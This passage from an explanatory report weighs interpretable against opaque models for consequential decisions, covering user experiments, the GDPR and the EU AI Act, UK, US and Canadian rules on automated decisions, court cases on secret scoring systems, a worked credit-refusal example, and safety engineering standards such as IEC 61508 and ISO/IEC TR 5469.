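In the third experiment, with 1,000 participants, people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. Those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes about as well as the rest. The researchers suspected that the weights had been distracting people from how unusual an apartment was. In a fourth experiment, with 800 participants, they showed some people a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Visible weights again made people who didn't see the message worse at correcting the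 model, but the researchers found no significant difference among those who did.

This finding may not hold for a parole board or a hospital, because the participants were not experts, they got a flat fee however well they guessed, and nobody suffered from a bad guess. A doctor who has used the same risk score for years might do much better. Still, an official with ten minutes per claim is also short of attention. The finding should worry anyone who plans to show every reviewer a model's full workings, because the visible eight-feature model did worst of all in the first two experiments.

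The researchers easily found the model's weakness by looking at its weights. The large weight on bathrooms meant that extra bathrooms would push the price too high, so they designed the misleading test case around it, which they say would have been harder with a black box. The visible weights therefore helped people who were searching for failures, even though they hindered people who were working through cases. This fits the pneumonia study, where the people reading the rules were also looking for problems.

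Later experiments have not shown that people use a model better when they can see how it works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals and showed about half of them the curves of an additive model. Among those who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% chose it when they had seen the curves and 60% when they had not. Across all 280 participants, the average error was 109 bikes for people who had seen the curves and 116 for the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. Letting people adjust the model's prediction by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose it from 51% to 74%.

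This study cannot rule out a small benefit, since Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,289 people to detect one reliably. They also showed the curves only once, before the predictions began, and did not check whether the participants studied them.

There is less evidence from courts on this point. The Public Safety Assessment is a points score for people awaiting trial, and its developers publish the points. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding between release and cash bail received the score in only some cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) used preliminary data from the trial and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research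 and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The trial compared a score with no score, so it doesn't show whether an opaque score would have done worse. It does suggest that a score simple enough to add up by hand will not necessarily change what a judge does.

A developer who relies on human override should therefore test it with the people who will do the job. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) offers a useful design, in which participants predict bike demand with a model that makes systematic errors and are tested on whether they can identify the conditions in which it does badly. They need more than general knowledge about bikes, because the right answers come from the model's actual errors. The benefits agency could give its officials a model with a known fault and count how many of the resulting bad flags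 they reject. The agency could also have officials record their own view of a claim before they see the score, and automatically mark unusual claims for them.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

If seeing how a model works does so little for the person making the decision, accuracy may matter more. The philosopher Alex John London makes this case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. They were right to use both, because experience and trials showed that patients got better. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation can support a useless treatment. London concludes that developers should show that a system is accurate and reliable for a particular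 use, and that putting explanation ahead of accuracy could harm patients.

For physical harm this is a strong argument. A patient with a tumour would presumably prefer a model that finds it to an interpretable one that misses it. But much depends on what counts as evidence that the system works. The pneumonia models passed the usual test, on patients outside their training data, and would still have sent asthmatic patients home. Finding the defect from outcomes alone would have required following the models' recommendations and watching for deaths among those patients. Reading the rule revealed it sooner and without harming anyone. London's standard requires evidence about the decision the system will guide, which is much more than a high AUC.

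The comparison with drugs also has a weak point. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but a model can become less accurate when it is used on patients who differ from those in its training data (distribution shift), or when a hospital changes how it records heart rates. A trial from three years ago may be weak evidence of how well the model works today. But this is a reason to keep testing models, including interpretable ones.

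London's argument does not carry over easily to decisions about benefits or parole. London wrote about medicine, where patient and doctor usually want the same outcome and someone can measure whether it happened. If a trial proved that a benefits agency's opaque model flagged fewer innocent people than any readable one, that would be a serious point in its favour, because some claimants would be spared a loss of income. But however accurate the model was, the people it did flag would still not have a reason they could respond to.

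A different objection is that human decisions are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), argue that critics often hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. We accept everyday reasons from a judge, such as that the defendant had missed two earlier hearings, without asking what went on in the judge's brain. Those reasons may not be the whole truth about how the judge decided. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at roughly this level should be enough for machines.

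They are right that comparing an opaque model with a perfectly candid official is unfair. The evaluator who ticked yes on question 19 gave no reasons. An agency that replaces its model with its staff's unrecorded hunches does not make its decisions easier to follow.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes justified. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and apply the argument to automated transport. Scale is one reason to agree with them. An official with an odd prejudice affects only the claims they handle, and colleagues may notice that their decisions differ, whereas a model with the same prejudice applies it to all 400,000 claimants, leaving no other decisions to compare. Human mistakes are also easier to predict. We expect a tired driver to react slowly,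 but we have much less idea what will confuse a vision system. These points apply to physical harm as much as to any other kind. They mainly support letting developers and inspectors see how the model works, since a passenger in a driverless car gains little from being able to read it.

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that people need to be able to look after their own interests when dealing with powerful institutions, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy. They must know the rules well enough to plan around them, and enough about a decision to challenge it if it was unfair. An institution that keeps people from knowing these things wrongs them whether it uses a neural network or a clerk, so the charge of a double standard does not apply to this argument.

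Vredenburgh's argument covers the moral and rights-based harm that London's leaves out, and probably some of the distress of facing an accusation that one cannot understand. It applies less to an unconscious patient during robotic surgery, who cannot plead their case at the time, although the family may need an explanation afterwards. It also requires something more specific than an interpretable model, since a claimant who receives a list of 300 weights still may not know what to say at an appeal. Rodríguez needed to know that one answer had moved his score from the bottom of the scale to near the top. For each candidate model, the benefits agency should ask whether it could truthfully tell a claimant something like that in a letter of ordinary length.

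## Checking what the law requires for decisions about people

When a bank turns down a loan applicant, the applicant often has a legal right to know why, so the bank can't just choose how much to explain. Before training a model, a developer should list the laws that cover the decision and check what each one requires. If a law bans opaque models, the developer has to use an interpretable one. If it requires reasons for each decision, the developer can use an opaque model only if they can find the true reasons for its decisions. If it requires only a process, such as an impact assessment, a notice or a human review, the developer can comply with almost any model.

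None of the main laws on decisions about people in the EU, the UK, the US or Canada contains a general ban on opaque models. But several require reasons for decisions, and courts have restricted secret systems by applying much older rights, such as the right to a fair procedure.

### The GDPR and two judgments about credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits them, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

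Neither article mentions interpretable models. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have settled much of what they mean for a developer.

The first, from December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score worked. A company that sells scores therefore cannot assume that only its customers have to explain them. Similarly, if officials at the benefits agency that flags claims for fraud checks approve nearly every flag, Article 22 may still apply even though they sign off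 each decision.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by giving the customer neither meaningful information about the logic behind the check nor a sufficient reason why it could not. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what the company must do in practice.

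The ECJ ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a concise and intelligible form, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The most useful detail for choosing a model, reported by the blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law (2025), is that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how far different data would have changed the result. It is not enough to send her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step.

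A bank using an interpretable linear model would still fail this standard if it sent an applicant the model's 300 weights. With an opaque model, a bank can at least change one input, run the model again and report how the output changed. But the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a surrogate model, because the surrogate did not produce the decision.

Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a company cannot use trade secrets as a reason to withhold all information from a data subject. If the company thinks some of the information needs protection, a court or data protection authority weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in the information.

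The Dutch data protection authority gave more detail in draft guidelines of April 2026. Hogan Lovells report that it wants organisations to publish a general explanation in advance and to give a specific one on request, including the weight of each factor in that person's case and any intermediate scores. For complex models, the authority discusses explaining which factors mattered most and what would have to change for the decision to be different, but warns that these explanations may need additional information. It also cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may" and "possibly" are unclear. A developer whose explanation method yields only plausible reasons would find it hard to write an honest letter about a decision without such words.

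The authority expects organisations to choose explanation techniques at the design stage. This is sensible advice for any developer, because one who first thinks about the letter explaining a decision after training the model may be unable to write a truthful one.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Euronews (2025) gives the analysis of CVs, the evaluation of school exams and the assessment of loan applications as examples. Three articles bear on the choice of model:

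- Article 13 requires the company that provides the system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it properly.
- Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to the temptation to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

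Articles 13 and 14 fall between a duty to give reasons and a duty to follow a process. A provider could probably meet them with an opaque model and good tools for interpreting its results. An interpretable model would make Article 13 easier to satisfy, but it would not necessarily satisfy Article 14. In the apartment-price experiments, visible weights did little to help people correct a model's mistakes.

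Article 86 covers more decisions than Article 22 of the GDPR because it also applies when software did not make the decision alone. A bank whose loan officers use their own judgment would still have to explain what the system contributed. But this right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, studied it together with the GDPR's rules.

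The EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery.

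In December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to a bank that scores loan applicants. Article 86 is separate from those obligations, among the Act's remedies, so the bank should take legal advice before assuming that the delay covers Article 86 too. The GDPR already applies to the bank. A model that goes into service in early 2027 will probably still be in use in December 2027, so it makes little sense to choose one that could not meet the later rules.

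### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025. *Automated Decision Making* (Duckmanton, 2025) describes the Act as treating high-risk and low-risk situations differently. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have applied since February 2026.

According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the rules on automated decisions apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved. An organisation can now make most such decisions without meeting one of the three EU exceptions. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that stricter rules remain where the system uses "special category" data, which includes facts about health and ethnicity. A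 benefits agency would therefore face the stricter rules if it scored claimants partly on their medical records, but might not if it used only their earnings.

In return for this freedom, the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to contest it and have a person review it. These duties concern process, so they have little direct effect on the choice of model. Their indirect effect is greater, because a reviewer who sees only the same unexplained score has no basis for checking it.

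People in the UK also keep their right to ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. UK courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* but do not have to follow it, so the exact standard is less certain than in the EU. The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, according to Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026).

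### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell them how to get those reasons. The lender cannot just say that the applicant scored too low or did not meet its internal standards. These requirements apply whether a model, a loan officer or both made the decision.

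Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against them. A US applicant may therefore learn that "length of employment" was a problem without learning what length would have been enough. In that respect the US duty is weaker than the European one. It can still be difficult to meet with an opaque model, because the lender has to know which few factors mattered most in each case.

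The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest item on a sample form if that item was not the real reason.

Guidance like this is easy to withdraw. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular still stands before basing a compliance plan on it. The duty to give reasons for a refusal comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies even without the circulars. Of all the rules here, this one comes closest to banning opaque models, because a lender cannot lawfully use a model to refuse anyone if it cannot reliably get the reasons from that model.

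Bank supervisors are separately concerned that a bank may lose money or mistreat customers by trusting a bad model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to examine whether each model was conceptually sound, compare its predictions with real outcomes, and have competent people who did not build it challenge it. They expected this even for models bought from a supplier who kept the details secret. Regulators have been relaxing and rewriting this guidance since 2025, so a bank should ask its supervisor which text now applies. Because this kind of supervision focuses on process, an opaque model can pass, although it is easier to judge whether a model is conceptually sound if people can read it.

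### Canada's impact levels

Canada has no general AI law. According to Arnold, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) in *Canada Trends and Developments*, the most ambitious attempt to pass one failed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election. But the federal government has binding rules for its own decisions, and they are the clearest example of duties that grow with the stakes.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments must complete before wholly or partly automating a decision. The answers produce a score and one of four impact levels. The Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets duties for each level. The duties in its 2023 text were as follows.

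| Level | Score | Usual effects of the decision | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | A published explanation of common results | The system may make it |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | An individual explanation with every refusal of a benefit or service | The system may make it |
| III: high | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | As for level II | A person must make it |
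| IV: very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | As for level II | A person must make it |

The duty to explain increases only once, between levels I and II. A department that wrongly refuses someone a small grant owes them the same kind of explanation as one that wrongly refuses them entry to the country. At the higher levels the directive adds human oversight instead, requiring a human decision-maker, a second expert reviewer, and approval by the department's deputy head (level III) or the Treasury Board (level IV).

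In November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more exact wording. Departments would have to tell a refused client the principal factors behind the result, such as by describing the decision tree, the scoring or the weights of certain factors, and how officers used it. Those examples fit interpretable models much better than a neural network. IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* reports that the Secretariat has since updated the directive, so a department should check the current appendix for its duties.

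In the scoring, the questions about the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs, contribute at most 15 of the 169 risk points, compared with 52 for impact and 55 for data. Replacing a neural network with a rule list will therefore rarely change the level. That seems right if the level is meant to measure the stakes, but it also means that a model with a low level isn't necessarily easy to explain.

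Good precautions can lower a system's level. A project that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points (62 of 77) has its risk score cut by 15%. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 points, or 53%, which puts it in level III. The reduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in level II. A person then no longer has to make the decision, even though it is no easier to reverse than before. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells teams to pick the lowest-scoring answer to any question they can't answer. This will tend to make a system look safer than it is early in a project, when the team knows least.

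The directive applies more widely than the European rules in one way. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that only give an officer a score or a summary, even if the officer makes the final decision, and it is not limited to AI. It would therefore cover the benefits agency's fraud model. The guide exempts systems that only do calculations or apply rules already set out in legislation. That exemption would not cover Robodebt's averaging, which was simple arithmetic but was not in the legislation. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and does not bind private banks.

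### Three court cases about secret systems

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after seeing COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The tool was opaque because the weighting of its inputs was secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to due process, because he could not check that the court had sentenced him on accurate information. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that they took account of gender.

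The court ruled against Loomis, reasoning that he could check the questions and answers behind the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it said judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The report containing the score must also carry written warnings, including one that the company has not revealed how the tool works. Loomis had objected that he wasn't given the reasons for his score, and the court responded with procedural rules. Glenn Rodríguez could also see his answers, but that did little to help him get his score corrected.

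A year later, teachers in Houston had more success in a case that was also about due process, this time before losing a job. Their school district rated them with software that estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and it could dismiss those with low scores. The supplier kept the formulas and code secret, even from the district, so no teacher could recalculate a score. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change everyone else's results.

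In 2017 a federal judge held that this claim could go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims and did not order the supplier to reveal its secrets. In the judge's view, if a public body's use of a secret algorithm for high-stakes decisions was incompatible with due process, the proper remedy was to stop using it. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. The case is therefore a useful warning to public bodies but a weaker precedent than people sometimes suggest.

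In February 2020, in a case brought by campaigners, the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind the Dutch government's SyRI system violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI linked government records on matters such as work, benefits, tax and housing, and flagged people who might be committing fraud. People did not learn that SyRI had processed their data, and the government disclosed neither the risk model nor the indicators it used. The government said that SyRI only compared existing files and did no deep learning, but the judges could not check this without seeing the model. They found that the law was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify so great an intrusion. The government did not appeal.

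All three cases were about secrecy, so an interpretable model that its supplier kept confidential would face the same challenges. It is much less clear how a court would treat a model that a public body had fully disclosed but that no one could understand. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggests that disclosure alone would not be enough, at least in the EU.

### Refusing systems that people cannot control

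The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020) comes closest to a ban, but it is not binding. It recommends that governments take a precautionary approach and require systems to be refused when they pose a high risk of irreversible damage or when, "due to their opacity, human control and oversight become ...".

The second ground depends on whether people can control the system, which they can sometimes do without understanding it. An investigator who receives a fraud flag from a neural network can ask for payslips and find out whether the claimant was paid twice. If the network instead predicted that a claimant would commit fraud next year, the investigator would have nothing to check the prediction against, and the case for refusal would be much stronger.

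The Council of Europe also wants particularly high standards for explaining both the process and the result when a system makes decisions that carry high risks to human rights. It says that people must be able to contest decisions and that no one may make them waive that right. It also says that public authorities should not use a system if an impact assessment finds significant risks to human rights that nobody can reduce.

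In public services and other high-risk settings, the recommendation also calls for "alternative and parallel modelling" to test a system against other options. It does not say that one of the options should be interpretable, but a government that followed it would at least have to build another model. The Council's 2026 COBRA resources have no equivalent for choosing between models.

### One refused loan

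Suppose a bank's software refuses a woman's request for a loan of 10,000 euros or dollars without anyone looking at her file. The bank is considering two models for such decisions. One is a points score with five features and a pass mark of 100. The other is a boosted-tree model, which adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

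The points score gives her 60.

| Feature | Her answer | Her points | Average among applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 4 months | 5 | 22 | 17 |
| Share of card limits in use | 90% | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Missed payments in the past year | One | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 30% | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| Time at current address | 6 years | 18 | 15 | None |
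| **Total** | | **60** | **102** | |

In the US, the bank's letter must give the principal reasons for the refusal. The commentary on Regulation B allows the bank to find them as in the table, by identifying the features where the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed. The letter would name her short time in the job, her heavy use of her card limits and the missed payment, but it need not mention points.

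In the EU, the bank's letter has to show which data counted and how different data would have changed the result. Suppose the applicant would have earned 30 points for three years in her job and 28 for using less than 30% of her card limits. The first change alone would bring her score to 85 and the second alone to 80, but both together would bring it to 105. The bank can write that in two sentences. If she has been in the job for four years and a clerk entered four months, she will see the mistake and how much it matters.

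The boosted trees model predicts a 12% risk that she will default, and the bank lends only when the risk is below 8%. The bank can run the model again with one answer changed. It can improve one of her answers, or it can take an applicant with good answers, whose risk is 4%, and make one of those answers as bad as hers.

| Feature | Improving her answer | Worsening the good applicant's answer |
|---|---|---|
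| Card limits in use: 90% or 30% | 12% to 7% | 4% to 6% |
| Time in job: 4 months or 3 years | 12% to 8% | 4% to 5% |
| Missed payments: one or none | 12% to 10% | 4% to 6% |

The bank can use the first column to state truthfully in an EU letter that it would have approved the loan if she had been using 30% of her card limits, with everything else the same. It found this by running the real model, not a surrogate. The result covers only the figure the bank tried, so it should also test 40%, 50% and so on, because a boosted-tree model's output can rise and fall between neighbouring values unless the developer prevents it. The bank still has to explain the general principles behind the decision, which this statement does not do.

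The reasons required in the US are harder to give. In the first column, her short time in the job matters twice as much as the missed payment, and in the second it matters half as much. Both columns are accurate. They differ because a short time in the job and heavy card use together add three percentage points of risk beyond what each adds alone, and there is no single correct way to divide those points between them. With three features, the bank could list them all. A real model may have hundreds, and then the bank's choice of method can determine which four it gives the applicant. Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing reasons, but the bank must be able to show that its method identifies factors that drove the decision.

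Involving a loan officer changes some of these duties, but not the US one. Article 22 of the GDPR may no longer apply, unless the officer draws strongly on the score. The EU's newer consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review where the lender's assessment involves automated processing. In the UK, the bank's duties to let the applicant respond and contest the decision depend on whether the officer was meaningfully involved.

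The law therefore allows the bank to consider both models for this loan. The bank can find the reasons for a points score by subtraction, but for the boosted trees it needs an explanation method that it has tested. If the tests show that the reasons are often wrong, the bank cannot lawfully use that model to refuse US applicants, however well it predicts who will repay.

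## Checking what safety engineering requires where people could be injured

Laws on decisions about people mostly help after something has gone wrong, by giving the person reasons or a way to appeal. Neither helps much if a robot has crushed someone. Engineers who build reactor shutdown systems and railway signals therefore try to establish, before anyone relies on a system, that it will very rarely fail dangerously. They need to predict what the system will do, which is different from explaining what it did.

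Their standards also cover fewer kinds of harm. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety systems, defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. A system could meet every standard described here and still humiliate people or break the law.

### How the hazard sets the rigour

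*Functional Safety*, a university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), describes functional safety as safety that comes from active systems, which detect a dangerous situation and respond to it. The main general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers first consider what could go wrong if the equipment had no safety systems, how often and with what consequences. The difference between that risk and the risk they will accept determines how reliable each safety function must be.

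Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once a year, and the operator will accept an explosion once in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That probability, 0.0002, falls in the third of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | If needed less than once a year, must fail fewer than | If needed more often or all the time, must fail dangerously less than once in |
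|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 times | 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 times | 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 times | 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 times | 100 million hours |

The level also determines how engineers must work, because these probabilities mostly describe hardware. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick at random, but a mistake in a program is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. IEC 61508 deals with such mistakes by controlling how people write software. Engineers begin with a requirement, such as "trip the reactor on high pressure", turn it into a design and then into code, and check each stage against the one before. The rules get stricter as the level rises. One manufacturer's safety controller doesn't allow loops in some of its programs, because they make a program harder to check.

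### Why a trained model fits badly

A trained model has no equivalent chain from requirement to code. Its training data take the place of a specification, and nobody can point to the part of a neural network that carries out a given requirement. The requirement itself can also be hard to write. In an example from TR 5469, a system must detect every pedestrian on the road, so the engineer has to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

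Neural networks are also awkward to repair. In ordinary safety software, engineers try to keep the measures against different hazards apart so that they can test each one separately. But if a developer adds night-time photographs to improve a network's detection of people in the dark, the new training may also change how it responds to cyclists in daylight.

Engineers have had a similar argument about software. Lundteigen recounts that until the 1980s the logic of safety systems ran on electrical relays, and many specialists distrusted software because it was less transparent and could hide faults for years. The first edition of IEC 61508 came out in 1998, after industry had worked out how to check programs, and software is now normal in safety systems. Neural networks might also become accepted, but the methods that made software acceptable depended heavily on people being able to read it.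 Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, think assurance for machine learning is unlikely ever to be as rigorous as assurance for conventional software.

### What the standards forbid, discourage and allow

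People disagree about whether the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 bans AI. Lundteigen writes that it does not permit AI, and gives reasons that include vague specifications and unpredictable behaviour. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, reads the standard more literally, as saying that AI is "not recommended" above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The relevant entry covers only one use of AI, correcting faults. A developer can still use a technique that is "not recommended" by justifying the choice to the independent assessor. This is difficult for an opaque model, because the assessor will still expect evidence that the usual techniques cannot supply.

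TR 5469 is more permissive, and its scheme is useful even outside industry. It first asks what methods exist for showing that a model is safe enough:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the model using existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III: nobody knows of methods that would fill it.

It then asks what the model does.

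| Usage level | Role of the model | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide automatically | A network that stops a saw when it sees a hand |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot decide | A diagnostic that reports a failing sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that proposes shutdown limits |
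| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision | A tool that sorts test results |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it | A network that steers a robot and so affects how often its emergency stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and walled off from it | A program that plans cleaning shifts |

A class III model is acceptable only at level D. At the other levels a class II model must meet extra requirements, and any model must finish learning before it goes into use.

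The classes do not match the division between interpretable and opaque models, but an interpretable model is more likely to reach class I. A simple linear function whose numbers an engineer chose by hand can go through the ordinary process, and so can a trained model if engineers can analyse and verify what it learned. They may be unable to do this for a large decision tree. A person can also study a trained model and rewrite what it found as ordinary software. For example, if engineers learn from a network that a certain vibration comes before a motor failure, they can program the machine to detect that vibration and leave the network out.

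TR 5469 gives guidance, not requirements, but Ladkin warns that courts may still treat it as evidence of good practice. He also shows that its description of how an AI system is structured omits some real designs, such as the network NASA used in experiments to adjust a damaged aircraft's controls in flight.

Binding requirements are in preparation. A 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, published for comment by BSI, the British standards body, covers class I models directly and class II models in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the specification sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. Under the draft, safety integrity levels (SILs) can apply to the hardware running a model of any class, so a SIL certificate for a chip is no evidence about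 the network running on it. The IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and its vote on another part was due to close on 13 November. A developer should check which edition is in force before relying on the 2010 wording.

Carmakers have their own standard, ISO 26262, which rates each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and whether the driver could still control the car. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI. It allows opaque models, but the manufacturer must set safety requirements for the model and its data, argue from evidence that the model meets them, and monitor it on the road. Railways are more cautious. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to the European standard for railway software that would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical.

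The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers models that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It too would allow a neural network if the developer can show how they controlled the data, training and testing. EASA's earlier guidance separates the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that a crew needs in flight. This distinction is helpful because a pilot who has twenty seconds to act needs very different information from a model than an investigator who has a year.

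### The FDA's test for clinical software

US medical regulation comes closer to making interpretability a criterion. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. One condition of this exemption is that the software lets clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

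In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this test and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation remains central. The FDA asks developers to describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language and to show the clinician the patient information that matters. It names no model family that fails. A points score that lists a pneumonia patient's risk factors would pass more easily than a neural network using the same facts, because a doctor could check the score against the patient.

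Software that analyses a medical image is a device however easy it is to follow, because it fails another of the FDA's conditions for being exempt. Software that fails the FDA's test can still be authorised under the rules for devices. The agency has authorised more than a thousand products that use AI under those rules, most of them for reading images. A developer may therefore not have to prove to the FDA that an interpretable model is safe and effective, but would have to provide that evidence for an opaque one. That seems sensible, although the apartment-price experiments are a reason to doubt that clinicians who can review a recommendation will do it well.

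### What to use when every candidate is opaque

An interpretable model needs inputs that mean something on their own, such as age or blood pressure. A one-megapixel colour photograph is three million numbers, and no one can tell from the brightness of a single pixel whether a person is in the road. If the person takes one step, they appear in different pixels. Researchers have built image models that people can partly follow, but for many camera and sensor tasks a developer will find that only opaque models work well enough.

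The developer should still decide who needs to understand what. In *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, Ward recommends writing this down as a requirement, for example that investigators can find the cause of an accident. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during a journey would help the driver of an automated car. They suggest that a more powerful opaque model might be justifiable if investigators could still analyse incidents.

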